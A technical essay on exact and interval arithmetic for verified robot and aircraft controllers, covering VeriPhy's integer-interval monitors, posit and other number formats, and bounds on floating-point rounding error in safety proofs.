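The program stops the robot when the control monitor returns "unknown", just as it does for "false". The original safety proof covers any unnecessary stops this causes, because the model allows the robot to stop in every cycle.

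### One check in numbers

The robot measures speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, so their product is in micrometres, the unit it uses for distance. With V = 250 mm/s and ε = 220 ms, εV is exactly 55,000 µm, or 5.5 cm. This multiplication needs no shift and loses no digits, unlike fixed-point multiplication of two fractions.

Its laser sensor can be off by 3 cm, or 30,000 µm. The table shows the test d ≥ εV for several readings when the controller proposes full speed.

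| Distance reading | Bounds on d | Is d ≥ 55,000 µm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 µm, assumed exact | 60,000 to 60,000 | true | drive |
| 60,000 ± 30,000 µm | 30,000 to 90,000 | unknown | stop |
| 90,000 ± 30,000 µm | 60,000 to 120,000 | true | drive |
| 20,000 ± 30,000 µm | −10,000 to 50,000 | false | stop |

Stopping is sensible when the distance to the obstacle is 60,000 ± 30,000 µm. If the obstacle is really 30,000 µm away, a cycle at full speed takes the robot 25,000 µm too far.

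Bohrer and colleagues' implementation treated every sensor reading as exact, with equal lower and upper bounds, instead of using such wide bounds. They noted only that wider intervals could in principle represent sensor error. The robot's calculations involve only whole numbers, so the bounds stayed equal throughout. The test could have returned "unknown" only after an overflow, and the numbers were far too small for that. The experiment shows that the program works on a real robot, but it did not measure how much caution wide intervals would add.

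### Why the proof still holds

Bohrer and colleagues proved three soundness theorems in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. All three assume that each variable's true value starts within its bounds.

- *Terms:* the true value of any expression lies within the bounds that the program computes for it.
- *Formulas:* if a test returns "true", the formula is true of the real numbers, and if it returns "false", the formula is false. If it returns "unknown", nothing follows.
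- *Programs:* for every run of the program on intervals, there is a run of the same program on real numbers that ends within the final bounds.

The proof of the theorem for terms shows that each operation preserves bounds. For addition, suppose r₁ ≤ u₁ and r₂ ≤ u₂. Then r₁ + r₂ ≤ u₁ + u₂, and the program computes u₁ + u₂ exactly in 64 bits. If the sum fits into 32 bits, it is a valid upper bound. If it is too large, the program stores plus infinity, which is above every real number. If it is too negative, the program stores minus infinity, which is also correct because, as an upper bound, it means "at or below the bottom of the range". Lower bounds work the same way in reverse. The proofs cover many such cases, and comments in the published code, *Theory Interval_Word32*, describe much of the work as "sheer case-analysis".

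The theorem for programs links the running code to the safety proof. The proof covers every run on real numbers, so the run that the theorem provides ends in a safe state. But this guarantees only that *some* state within the final bounds is safe. With exact readings, the bounds contain only one state, so it must be the actual one. With wide bounds, one would want a proof that *every* state within them is safe. That claim is stronger than the theorem as stated, but it should be provable, because when the plant monitor returns "true", its formula holds for every value within the bounds.

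Bohrer and colleagues then wrote the loop in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that this version behaves like the interval program. The compiler's correctness theorem extends this proof to machine code for ARM and Intel-type processors. Six outside functions connect the code to the robot, for example to read sensors and drive motors. The program frees unused memory at the end of every cycle so memory management doesn't cause unpredictable delays.

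### The robot experiment

The test used a GoPiGo3, a small two-motor robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, with a top speed of 25 cm/s. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. In micrometres, 75 cm is 750,000, which fits in 20 bits, so 32-bit integers were more than enough. Each cycle took 180 to 220 ms, mostly because the distance sensor had only a Python driver. The integer arithmetic took little of that time.

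A correct controller, which stopped when it had to, never triggered the control monitor, suggesting that the monitor was not needlessly strict. A faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor overruled it at about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot came to rest at about 2.6 cm. The threshold was 5.5 cm, but the robot travels about 5 cm per cycle at full speed, so its first reading below the threshold can be well below it. The robot followed the obstacle when it moved away and stopped before reaching it when it moved closer. In simulations, the plant monitor detected large sensor disturbances and obstacles that moved in ways the model rules out.

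The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, although the real one needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed. Bohrer and colleagues handled this by including the stopping distance in the sensed distance. They also set ε to 220 ms, the length of the slowest cycle they measured, which left no slack. A slower cycle would violate t⁺ ≤ ε, but the program could detect this only after the robot had driven for too long.

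### Proof effort and remaining assumptions

KeYmaera X has no theory of machine integers, so Bohrer and colleagues exported its proofs to a checker that they had verified in Isabelle/HOL. This took about 7,000 lines of proof, on top of an existing 15,000. The robot's safety proof has on the order of 200,000 steps, which would have taken days to check inside Isabelle but took 6.5 seconds with a compiled version of the checker. With this groundwork in place, VeriPhy generates the monitors and their proofs automatically. It has also done so for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration.

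The final guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- *Real arithmetic:* KeYmaera X sends statements such as "if d ≥ εV and v ≤ V, then d ≥ εv" to a solver, and the checker accepts the solver's results without proof. Solvers that produce checkable proofs exist, but Bohrer and colleagues considered them too slow for large problems.
- *Sensors and motors:* the sensors must return the true values, and the motors must carry out the commands.
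- *Memory isolation:* the untrusted controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory.
- *Enough memory:* the compiled program may exit if it runs out of memory, and the guarantee then no longer applies.
- *Translation between provers:* Bohrer and colleagues translated some definitions by hand from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4, the prover behind CakeML. The parser that reads the exported proofs is also unverified.

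The assumption about sensors is the least realistic, since this sensor could be off by 3 cm and detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. The plant monitor can catch readings that contradict the model, but not a constant error. If every reading were 3 cm too large, a reading of 5.5 cm would permit full speed with the obstacle 2.5 cm away. The robot would hit it, and the next reading, 3 cm, would still pass the plant monitor.

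### How much caution do intervals add?

Using sensor intervals wide enough to cover the sensor's error would require changes to the monitors. The control monitor includes the condition d⁺ = d, because setting a speed should not change the distance. If d lies between 60,000 and 120,000 µm, so does d⁺, but two numbers in that range need not be equal. The formula theorem therefore prevents the monitor from returning "true", and the robot would never move, however far away the obstacle was. A developer could safely remove this condition, since the program copies d to d⁺.

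The plant monitor would raise false alarms as well. Suppose the reading is 90,000 ± 30,000 µm, the true distance is 60,000 µm, and the robot drives one full cycle at top speed. It is then 5,000 µm from the obstacle, which the model allows. But even a perfectly accurate reading of 5,000 µm gives bounds of −25,000 and 35,000 µm, so the program cannot confirm that d ≥ 0 and reports a violation. To rule out such alarms, the robot would have to leave another 60,000 µm of clearance, twice the sensor error. It could then drive at full speed only when the reading is at least 145,000 µm, instead of 85,000 µm.

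The model also adds caution because its test compares d with εV even when the controller proposes a speed well below V. At 100 mm/s, the robot travels only 22,000 µm per cycle, but the monitor stops it whenever d is below 55,000 µm. Replacing εV with εv⁺ in the model would remove the extra 33,000 µm, and the same safety proof would work.

Longer calculations can widen the bounds even when the inputs are accurate, and the dependency problem can make a short test inconclusive. Bohrer and colleagues give x ≤ x + y as an example of a test that returns "true" when x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. The inequality always holds for these values, but x + y has bounds of 1 and 3, which overlap with those of x, so a test that only compares bounds, as their rule for < does, would return "unknown".

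VeriPhy's monitors limit this problem because they are short and take fresh sensor readings every cycle, so the width doesn't build up. If a robot instead estimated its position by adding up its movements, and measured its speed only to within ±1 mm/s, its position bounds would be 7.2 m apart after an hour.

Bounds can also spread when the true uncertainty doesn't grow. Suppose a program repeatedly rotates a point by replacing (x, y) with (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y). Rotation preserves distances, so a small region of possible points stays the same size. But separate bounds on x and y describe an upright box, and each step needs a new upright box that contains the tilted old one. If the box starts as a square, its sides grow by a factor of 1.4 at every step and are more than 800 times as long after 20 steps.

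One remedy is to split an interval into smaller pieces and combine the results. For x between 0 and 1, the true maximum of 4x(1 − x) is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. With ten equal pieces the bound falls to 1.2, and with a hundred to 1.02. Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell proved in Isabelle/HOL that such splitting converges for a broad class of functions (*Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification*). However, a hundred pieces require a hundred evaluations, and in this example the bound approaches 1 without reaching it. Rewriting the expression as 1 − (2x − 1)² gives exactly 1 in a single evaluation, provided the program computes the square as one operation. It is therefore often worth simplifying a monitor's formula before compiling it.

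### Later pipelines

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, applied VeriPhy to a simulated car that accelerates and follows curved paths. They proved that the car stays within a given tolerance of its path, obeys the speed limits and can always reach its goal. In simulations with a tolerance of 1 m, no controller caused a safety violation. The control monitor rarely failed, but the plant monitor failed more often because the simulated physics was more complicated than the model. Aggressive driving caused more failures than cautious driving. Their guarantee did not explicitly cover sensor error. Earlier proofs in the same logic did, but deriving monitors from such models was still work in progress.

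Bohrer also published the integer intervals as a reusable Isabelle library. Bohrer and Platzer worked on a new foundation for such tools in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, which treats the controller and its environment as opponents in a game. In their logic, a proof that the controller can win corresponds to a strategy that a computer can carry out, so a tool could generate control and monitoring code from the proof. According to *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, later tools built on this idea produce more robust implementations and support more kinds of models. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) instead produces C code from models in which several processes exchange messages.

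*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier step, finding the control envelope. Fast floating-point software searches for an envelope, and KeYmaera X then verifies the result. The software represents sets of states as zonotopes, which are shapes such as parallelograms that can tilt with the motion and so avoid the growth of upright boxes in the rotation example. Showing that an envelope is safe requires a proof that all states reachable within one control cycle lie inside a permitted set, which means proving that one zonotope contains another.

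The floating-point solver finds numbers that serve as a witness, or evidence, that one set lies inside another. In one dimension, the interval from −1 to 1 lies inside the interval from −3 to 3 because every number λ in the smaller one equals 3 × (λ/3), and λ/3 is between −1 and 1. The witness is the factor 1/3. Finding an exact witness in rational arithmetic would be orders of magnitude slower for large problems, according to Hellwig and colleagues, so they accept an approximate one, such as 0.3333, and convert it to a fraction. Since 3 × 0.3333 is 0.9999, this witness falls 0.0001 short of the required 1. The theorem still applies because 0.3333 is far enough below the limit of 1 to make up the difference. KeYmaera X has to check only a few exact equations and inequalities, so nobody has to trust the floating-point search.

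Hellwig and colleagues applied the method to a point mass and to a model of a jet engine. In both cases they checked only visually that one set contained the other, although they note that their theorem could supply a formal proof for the point mass. The method certifies the envelope but not the code that enforces it, so a developer would still need to turn the envelope into a monitor with executable arithmetic, such as VeriPhy's integer intervals.

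## Would posits or other new number formats help?

With VeriPhy's integer intervals, the programmer must choose a unit and a range for every quantity. Several newer formats are meant to give better results than floating point without that work. The best known is the posit, which John Gustafson proposed in 2017. But posits also round, so a real-number proof still needs an argument about rounding error, which is often harder to make for posits than for floating point. The posit standard also includes an exact accumulator, the quire, which helps with proof transfer, but hardware designers can build one for ordinary floats too.

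### How a posit stores a number

A posit has a sign bit, a regime, up to two exponent bits and a fraction. The regime is a run of identical bits that ends at the first opposite bit. It encodes an integer r, which is k − 1 for a run of k ones and −k for a run of k zeros. With exponent e and fraction f, a positive posit equals (1 + f) × 2⁴ʳ⁺ᵉ.

In the 8-bit posit 0 10 01 100, the sign bit 0 makes the value positive, and the regime 10 is a run of a single 1, so r = 0. The exponent bits 01 give e = 1, and the fraction bits 100 give f = 4/8. The value is therefore 1.5 × 2 = 3.

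Very large and very small numbers need a long regime, which leaves fewer bits for the fraction. The largest 8-bit posit, 0 1111111, is 2²⁴, and the next one down, 0 1111110, is 2²⁰.

Two bit patterns have special meanings. All zeros is 0, and a 1 followed by all zeros is NaR ("Not a Real"), the result of every invalid operation, such as 0/0 or √−1. Earlier versions of the format let the number of exponent bits vary. According to *Closing the Gap Between Float and Posit Hardware Efficiency* (Jonnalagadda, Thotli and Gustafson, 2026), the 2022 standard fixed it at two after five years of experiments.

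### The case for posits

*Beating Floating Point at its Own Game*, the 2017 paper that introduced posits, presents them as a direct replacement for floats, with higher accuracy, a larger range, identical results on every system and simpler exceptions. Proponents of posits argue that most calculations use numbers fairly close to 1, so a format should be most precise there. They also consider the IEEE formats wasteful, because the 64-bit format has 9,007,199,254,740,990 ways to write "not a number" (Gustafson, 2017).

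Between 1/16 and 16, a 32-bit posit has 27 fraction bits and a 32-bit float has 23, so the posit is 16 times more precise. The posit is at least as precise as the float from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶, a range called the golden zone.

Some published examples make posits look more accurate than they usually are. Jonnalagadda and colleagues point out that the 16-bit posit for π is over 100 times more accurate than the 16-bit float. For numbers near π, the posit has only one more fraction bit, which typically halves the error. The rest of the improvement arises because π happens to lie very close to a posit. Muller's *Advertising Tips for Computer Number System Designers* (2021) offers mock advice on how to show that your favourite number system beats all others.

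Gustafson, who proposed posits, describes them in his slides as "cheap, uncertain, 'good enough'" and assigns rigorous calculation instead to a companion format called valids, the counterpart of intervals.

### When twice 13 is 24

No posit equals 0.1, so the braking clock from the first section still depends on rounding. With 32-bit posits, the clock reads 1 + 2⁻²⁷ after ten ticks, and the controller brakes on time because the last few roundings go up. With 8-bit posits, each tick is stored as 13/128 and the clock already reads 1 after nine ticks, so the controller brakes early.

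Doubling a posit can also cause rounding, whereas doubling a float is exact unless it overflows, because only the exponent changes. The 8-bit posit 0 10 11 101 is 13, but 26 needs a longer regime, which leaves only two fraction bits. It falls halfway between the nearest posits, 24 and 28, and rounds to 24 under the rule for ties. As a result, (13 + 13) − 13 is 11, while 13 + (13 − 13) is 13. A compiler that regroups posit operations can therefore change the result, just as with floats, even on hardware that computes each operation identically.

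*Posits* (de Dinechin, Forget and colleagues, 2019) reviews which properties of floating point carry over to posits. Sterbenz's theorem about exact subtraction still holds. The method for recovering the rounding error of a sum also appears to work, except near the ends of the range. But the rounding error of a product is not always a posit, so Shewchuk's exact geometric tests, which store that error as a float, would need a new design. Standard code for exponentials ends with a multiplication by a power of two, which is exact for floats but not for posits.

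The loss of a uniform error bound matters more. Theorems about floating point usually assume a fixed limit on each operation's relative error, such as 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floats. For posits, the limit depends on the size of the result.

| Size of the result | Largest relative error, 32-bit posit | Largest relative error, 32-bit float |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 to 16 | 2⁻²⁸ | 2⁻²⁴ |
| about 10⁶ | 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻²⁴ |
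| about 3 × 10⁸ | 2⁻²¹ | 2⁻²⁴ |
| just above 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) | 2⁻¹³ | 2⁻²⁴ |
| just above 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 2⁻³ | 2⁻²⁴ |

Relative error has no limit below the smallest positive 32-bit posit, 2⁻¹²⁰, because every smaller positive result rounds up to that number. De Dinechin and colleagues converted the constants that define the units of physics to 32-bit posits and floats. The speed of light in metres per second is off by 74 as a posit and by 10 as a float. Planck's constant is off by 16% as a posit. Multiplying a constant as small as Planck's by a very large number can give a result near 1 that has many digits, few of them correct.

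The choice of unit therefore affects accuracy. Near 300 m, neighbouring 32-bit posits are about 8 µm apart if the program measures in metres and 256 µm apart if it measures in micrometres, as VeriPhy's robot does. Neighbouring floats are 31 or 32 µm apart in either case. *Posits* calls this loss of scale invariance "extremely dangerous" if posits are to replace floating point completely.

Defenders of posits point out that theorems about floats have exceptions too, because they exclude overflow and underflow. A prover can treat posits the same way. If range analysis shows that every value stays within the golden zone, the 32-bit posit satisfies the float's error bound or a tighter one. But the prover has to show that every intermediate result has a magnitude between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, whereas for floats the limits are about 10⁻³⁸ and 10³⁸.

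A variant called the b-posit largely removes the problem. Jonnalagadda and colleagues limit the regime to six bits and use five exponent bits, so a 32-bit b-posit always has at least 20 fraction bits. Its relative error stays below about 2⁻²¹ across a range of roughly 10⁻⁵⁸ to 10⁵⁸. They note that having a minimum number of fraction bits is important for theorems in numerical analysis. The b-posit is not part of the 2022 standard.

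### Overflow and the single error value

Posits never overflow to infinity. A result that is too large is instead replaced by the largest posit. This is called saturation, and it can't be detected from the stored number. The expression x²/√(x³ + 1), which overflowed in 64-bit floating point at x = 2⁴⁰⁰, already fails at x = 2¹⁰⁰ with 64-bit posits, because x³ should be 2³⁰⁰ but the largest posit is 2²⁴⁸. The program returns 2⁷⁶ instead of about 2⁵⁰, which is too large by a factor of about 67 million. So a prover still has to show that no operation saturates.

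Posits don't underflow to zero either, so if ab = 0, then a or b is 0. In 64-bit floating point, by contrast, 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10⁻²⁰⁰ is 0. It is therefore easier to prove that a program never divides by zero if it uses posits. But repeatedly halving a nonzero posit never gives 0, so a loop that halves a posit until it equals 0 won't stop.

With NaR, unlike NaN, "t ≥ 1" and "not t < 1" are also always the same test. Mallasén, Schiavone and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Energy Efficiency of Wearables Using Low-Precision Posit Arithmetic with PHEE*, explain that NaR equals itself and is less than every other posit, so a processor can compare posits as signed integers. NaR isn't necessarily safer than NaN, though. A controller that brakes when "not t < 1" brakes on NaN but not on NaR, and one that brakes when a distance is below a threshold does the opposite.

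Mixing posits and floats adds another risk. Under the 2022 standard, as quoted in the forum thread *Posit Standard (2022)*, NaR becomes NaN when a program converts a posit to a float. The same test can give a different result after the conversion, so a proof has to cover the conversion separately, as in the Patriot and Ariane cases.

### Exact sums of products

The quire is a fixed-point register wide enough to add products of posits without rounding. For 32-bit posits it has 512 bits: a sign, 31 bits for carries, 240 for the whole part and 240 for the fraction. The largest possible product is 2²⁴⁰ and the smallest positive one is 2⁻²⁴⁰, so every product fits. The carry bits leave room to add up to 2³¹ − 1 products. The program rounds once, when it converts the total back to a posit.

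Ordinary 64-bit floating point evaluates 10⁸ × 10⁸ + 1 × 1 − 10⁸ × 10⁸ as 0, for the reason described in the first section, while a quire for 64-bit posits gives 1. The quire's additions are exact, so their order doesn't affect the result, which is why proponents can promise reproducible dot products.

For a proof, the quire provides exact arithmetic, as fractions of unlimited length do, but with a fixed size and a predictable running time. The braking test v² ≤ 2bd needs only the sign of v·v − b·d − b·d, and the quire holds that value exactly. Shewchuk's orientation test expands to six products of two coordinates each, so its sign is exact too, without a filter or an error bound. A controller that updates its state with sums of constants times variables needs to round each variable only once per cycle.

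The quire is exact for only one level of multiplication. To multiply three variables, or to use the result of one dot product in another, a program must first round the intermediate result to a posit. That rounding is coarse when the result is large, and de Dinechin and colleagues asked whether floats with a quire might be better than posits with one.

Floating point can also use a long accumulator, which Ulrich Kulisch proposed decades before posits, although IEEE 754 does not require one. Alonso, Sacristán and colleagues (2026), in *High-frequency Multispeculative Multiply-Accumulation Unit for Fused Posit Arithmetic*, describe it as slightly larger than the quire. That is fair for 32-bit numbers, where the accumulator needs about 586 bits with the same allowance for carries. For 64-bit numbers, it needs about 4,228 bits, while the quire has 1,024, because 64-bit floats cover a much wider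 range than 64-bit posits. A developer who has proved tight bounds on the inputs can use a much shorter accumulator in either format; for example, 96 bits are more than enough for products of 32-bit integers.

### Area, delay and energy

A posit circuit has to find the end of the regime before it can locate the exponent and fraction, while a float's fields are always in the same place. Jonnalagadda and colleagues compared the circuits that unpack each format, using a 45-nanometre manufacturing process and worst-case inputs.

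| Unpacking circuit | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Peak power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 373 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 32-bit posit | 1,890 | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| 32-bit b-posit | 553 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 64-bit float | 1,034 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 64-bit posit | 4,047 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 64-bit b-posit | 994 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The standard posit circuit is four to five times as large as the float circuit. The b-posit's worst-case energy for unpacking and repacking combined matches the float's at 32 bits and is 40% lower at 64 bits. These figures leave out the arithmetic between the two steps, which takes up much of a real unit, and Gustafson is one of the designers, so an independent comparison of complete units would be more convincing.

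Posits can save energy when they let a program use shorter numbers. Mallasén and colleagues found that a cough detector for wearable devices was almost as accurate with 16-bit posits as with 32-bit floats, whereas 16-bit floats lost more accuracy. In a 16-nanometre process, their 16-bit posit coprocessor, which had no quire, was 38% smaller than a 32-bit floating-point one. It used 27% less energy on the detector's main calculation when both ran equivalent hand-written code, and 19% less when a compiler optimised the floating-point version. Mallasén and colleagues also say that posits need more resources than floats of the same length, and that fixed point is generally the most energy-efficient choice wherever it is accurate enough.

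The quire also takes up about half the area of a posit arithmetic unit, according to an earlier finding cited by Alonso and colleagues. They split its long adder into independent pieces that pass on their carries one cycle late. Together with a faster multiplier and a reorganised pipeline, this made their units nearly a fifth smaller than the earlier design and cut energy use by more than half, at 2 GHz in a 28-nanometre process. They compared the result only with other posit units.

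Delayed carries have to settle at the end of each sum, which takes a variable number of cycles. With 64 pieces, the 32-bit unit needs an estimated 6.5 cycles on average but 64 in the worst case. With four pieces, the figures are 2.3 and 4. A controller with hard deadlines has to reserve enough time for the worst case, so fewer, longer pieces suit it better.

### Proof libraries

Several mature libraries support proofs about floating-point code. Flocq, by Boldo and Melquiond, covers the format and its rounding errors in Rocq. *A Formal Model of IEEE Floating Point Arithmetic* (Yu, 2026) provides an Isabelle model that can also generate executable code. The documentation for the theorem prover Lean covers a built-in model of the IEEE formats, and *FloatSpec* is listed on Reservoir as a port of Flocq to Lean with some proofs unfinished. The solver Z3 also supports floats.

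Much less work of this kind exists for posits. Rashid, Gauhar and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Universal Numbers using Theorem Proving*, formalised the posit format in higher-order logic, citing the safety-critical uses of such numbers. De Dinechin and colleagues checked their conjecture about the rounding error of sums by testing every case for 8-bit and 16-bit posits. An exhaustive test is as good as a proof for those lengths, but two 32-bit posits have 2⁶⁴ combinations, far too many to test. De Dinechin and colleagues concluded that error analysis needed rebuilding for posits and that they didn't know how to do it.

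In *Understanding Bankers' Rounding for Posits* (2025), a discussion among posit users, one contributor suggested proving in Coq that infinitely long posits are equivalent to the real numbers. He believed this was true but had no proof. PositDebug, a testing tool from Nagarakatte's group at Rutgers University, runs a program alongside a high-precision copy and reports where the two diverge. It finds errors on the inputs tested but gives no guarantee about others.

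The gap could be closed. Zorn shows that many number systems, including posits, amount to real arithmetic followed by a rounding rule, so a library could reuse much of its theory and replace the facts about rounding. Until someone does that work for posits, a developer who chooses them has to do more of the proof from scratch. As a compromise, de Dinechin and colleagues suggest storing numbers in memory as short posits and calculating in longer floats, which avoids most of this extra work. Converting a 16-bit posit to a 32-bit float is exact, so the prover can use the existing float theorems and add one rounding error for each store.

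### Takums, logarithms, decimals and machine-learning formats

Takums, by Laslo Hunhold, resemble posits but use at most 11 bits to record a number's scale. A 32-bit takum therefore always has at least 20 bits for the significand, which gives a prover a uniform error bound again. *Beating Posits at Their Own Game* (2024) tests a version that stores the significand as a logarithm. With 16 bits, 36.6% of its multiplications are exact, compared with 3.3% for posits. The reciprocal of a takum is always a takum, so a × (1/a) is exactly 1, which is not true in 64-bit floating point when a = 49. However, addition and subtraction are less accurate.

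Logarithmic number systems store a number as a sign and the logarithm of its size, in fixed point. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms, which is exact unless the result leaves the range. The test v² ≤ 2bd would be exact for any stored values, because it contains only products. But addition can require rounding. With base-2 logarithms, even 1 + 2 must be rounded, because log₂ 3 is irrational and so 3 can't be stored exactly. This would make a proof about a clock or a budget much harder than with integers.

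Decimal floating point, also defined in IEEE 754, stores 0.1 exactly. The braking clock therefore reads exactly 1 after ten ticks, and a proof about it in exact arithmetic carries over with a range check. With seven decimal digits, the clock is exact up to a million seconds (about eleven and a half days). It then stops advancing, because adding 0.1 to 1,000,000 rounds back to 1,000,000. Division by 3 still rounds, and so do products with too many digits. Decimal arithmetic helps mainly when a specification uses decimal constants, and an integer count of tenths does the same job more simply.

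The draft standard IEEE P3109 defines a family of very short floating-point formats for machine learning. It specifies each operation by converting the inputs to real numbers, infinities or NaN and then applying real arithmetic, with explicit rules for rounding and saturation (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026, *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*). Its function definitions have been mechanically checked. A prover therefore starts with a precise link between the real-number model and the hardware. But the formats have so few digits that the error bounds are large, and some theorems about floating point assume more precision than the shortest formats have.

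P3109 also includes stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. In a format with four significant binary digits, the numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.25 apart, so a clock at 2 that adds 0.1 each tick and rounds to nearest stays at 2 forever. With stochastic rounding, the clock moves up on about 40% of ticks and keeps the right time on average. A proof that covers every possible run must still include the one in which the clock never moves. The chance of that over 100 ticks is less than one in 10²², but a proof that uses this fact has to establish a probability rather than a certainty, and it needs an assumption about the random number generator.

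## How much rounding error can a safety proof absorb?

The main alternative to exact arithmetic is to keep rounding and prove that it does no harm. Engineers work out how far the rounded results can be from those of the real-number model, then prove that the system stays safe even if every command is off by that amount. Physical controllers need a safety margin anyway, because sensors and motors are much less accurate than processors, and rounding usually uses only a tiny part of that margin. But some published safety proofs leave no margin, so even the smallest error invalidates them.

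### From one rounding to a thousand

Error analysis starts from a simple model of a single floating-point operation. If ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then

computed result = (a ∘ b)(1 + e) + d

The relative error e is at most u in size, where u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) for 32-bit floats and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit floats. The term d covers the error in products and quotients too close to zero for the format to store with full precision. Its size is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in the 32-bit format, and it is always 0 for addition and subtraction. The model assumes rounding to nearest and no overflow, so the prover must first bound the size of every number.

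Linear controllers and neural networks spend most of their time on dot products, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. The computer rounds each product once and then rounds again after each of the n − 1 additions. The first product goes through all the additions, so it ends up multiplied by n factors of the form 1 + e, and no other product has more. Since (1 + u)ⁿ is at most 1/(1 − nu) when nu is below 1, these factors together change a product by at most nu/(1 − nu) of its size. The error of the whole dot product is therefore at most

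nu/(1 − nu) × (|x₁y₁| + |x₂y₂| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

plus roughly n × 2⁻¹⁵⁰ for products near zero. The table gives the first factor for several lengths.

| Length n | 32-bit floats | 64-bit floats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 100,000 | 0.0060 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,000,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

If a controller uses 32-bit floats to add 1,000 products, each at most 1 in absolute value, the result is within 0.06 of the true sum. With ten million products, the error bound is larger than the sum of the products' absolute values, so it is useless.

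The bound holds for any order of the additions, so a compiler that regroups the sum doesn't invalidate it. But some orders allow a much tighter bound. If the program adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each of 1,000 products goes through only ten additions. The prover can then replace n in the formula with 11.

The error can still be large compared with the result if positive and negative products cancel, as in the orientation test. In 32-bit floating point, 4097 × 4097 − 4096 × 4098 evaluates to 0 instead of 1, and the bound allows an error of about 4. This error may not matter if the result is a distance in micrometres, but it does if the program needs only the sign.

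### When rounding changes the branch

ACCoRD, an aircraft collision-avoidance algorithm, uses such a sign to choose which way an aircraft should turn. It calculates E = sₓv_y − s_yvₓ from the relative position s and relative velocity v of two aircraft, and returns 1 if E is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The aircraft don't negotiate, so their safety depends on both making compatible choices. Titolo (2020) warns that taking the wrong branch can produce uncoordinated manoeuvres.

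Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, call a test unstable if some input gives it a different result in floating point than in real arithmetic. They replace each such test with two stricter ones. If ε is a bound on the rounding error of E, the test "E > 0" becomes:

- If the computed E is greater than ε, take the first branch.
- If it is at most −ε, take the second branch.
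- Otherwise, return a warning.

A result larger in magnitude than its error bound must have the right sign, as in a floating-point filter. Titolo and colleagues proved in the theorem prover PVS that whenever the new program returns a result rather than a warning, the original program takes the same branch in floating point as in real arithmetic.

The bound ε comes from PRECiSA, a tool that takes the ranges of the inputs and produces an error bound and a PVS proof of it. For ACCoRD's expression in 64-bit floating point, with inputs between −100 and 100, PRECiSA gives 6.48 × 10⁻¹². Rounding the four inputs accounts for 2.84 × 10⁻¹² of this, the two multiplications for 1.82 × 10⁻¹², and the subtraction for 1.82 × 10⁻¹². PRECiSA's bound is fixed in advance, so it has to cover the largest inputs, whereas Shewchuk's filter recalculates its bound from the actual numbers each time.

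The transformed program can never return 0, because ruling out both a positive and a negative E would require a computed value that is both at least ε and at most −ε. A program with exact arithmetic could return 0 when the true value is 0.

Titolo and colleagues also transformed a geofencing program, which checks whether a drone is inside a permitted polygon. The program goes around the polygon edge by edge and counts how many times the edges wind around the drone. A wrong branch on one edge can make the count wrong, even if the drone is far from the boundary. For random points in a square around the polygon, the original and transformed programs gave the same results. For points very close to an edge, the transformed program always returned a warning. Some of these warnings were false, because ε overestimates the actual error. As the points got closer to the edge, the share of warnings that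 were false approached half. A drone that turns back at every warning would lose only a thin strip of its permitted area.

This first version handled only comparisons with 0. To test a ≤ b, the program must subtract b from a, which introduces another rounding error that needs its own bound. The first version also didn't support loops. Titolo describes a later release, PRECiSA 4.0, that analyses programs with conditionals and loops of limited length.

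### Proof tools and compilers

Analysing rounding error by hand is slow and error-prone for more than a few lines of code, so most people writing these proofs use tools. Flocq, a Rocq library, provides general theorems about rounding. Gappa takes an expression with its roundings marked, derives a bound using interval arithmetic and algebraic rewriting, and produces a proof that Rocq can check. Daisy turns a formula over the real numbers into fixed-point or floating-point code that meets a given error limit.

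Finding a bound that a tool can prove may take several attempts. Munoz (2016) describes a procedure that begins with guessed bounds. Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, turns them into logical conditions, which Gappa tries to prove. The engineer then tightens the bounds if Gappa succeeds and loosens them if it fails.

Other tools also generate the code. According to NASA's *PRECiSA* page, a companion tool, ReFlow, translates a real-number program in PVS into C, with annotations that relate each floating-point result to its real counterpart. In *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code*, Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020) combined PRECiSA, Frama-C and PVS to generate and verify C programs with safe guards. Bernardes Fernandes Ferreira (2023) reports on using this approach for DAIDALUS, NASA's library for keeping aircraft well clear of each other.

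Simplifying a formula before analysing its rounding error can help. Aircraft broadcast their positions in a compressed format, and Titolo describes a verified floating-point program for the calculation this requires. Its developers first simplified the formula, then proved in PVS that the new version was equivalent to the original over the real numbers, and only then dealt with rounding.

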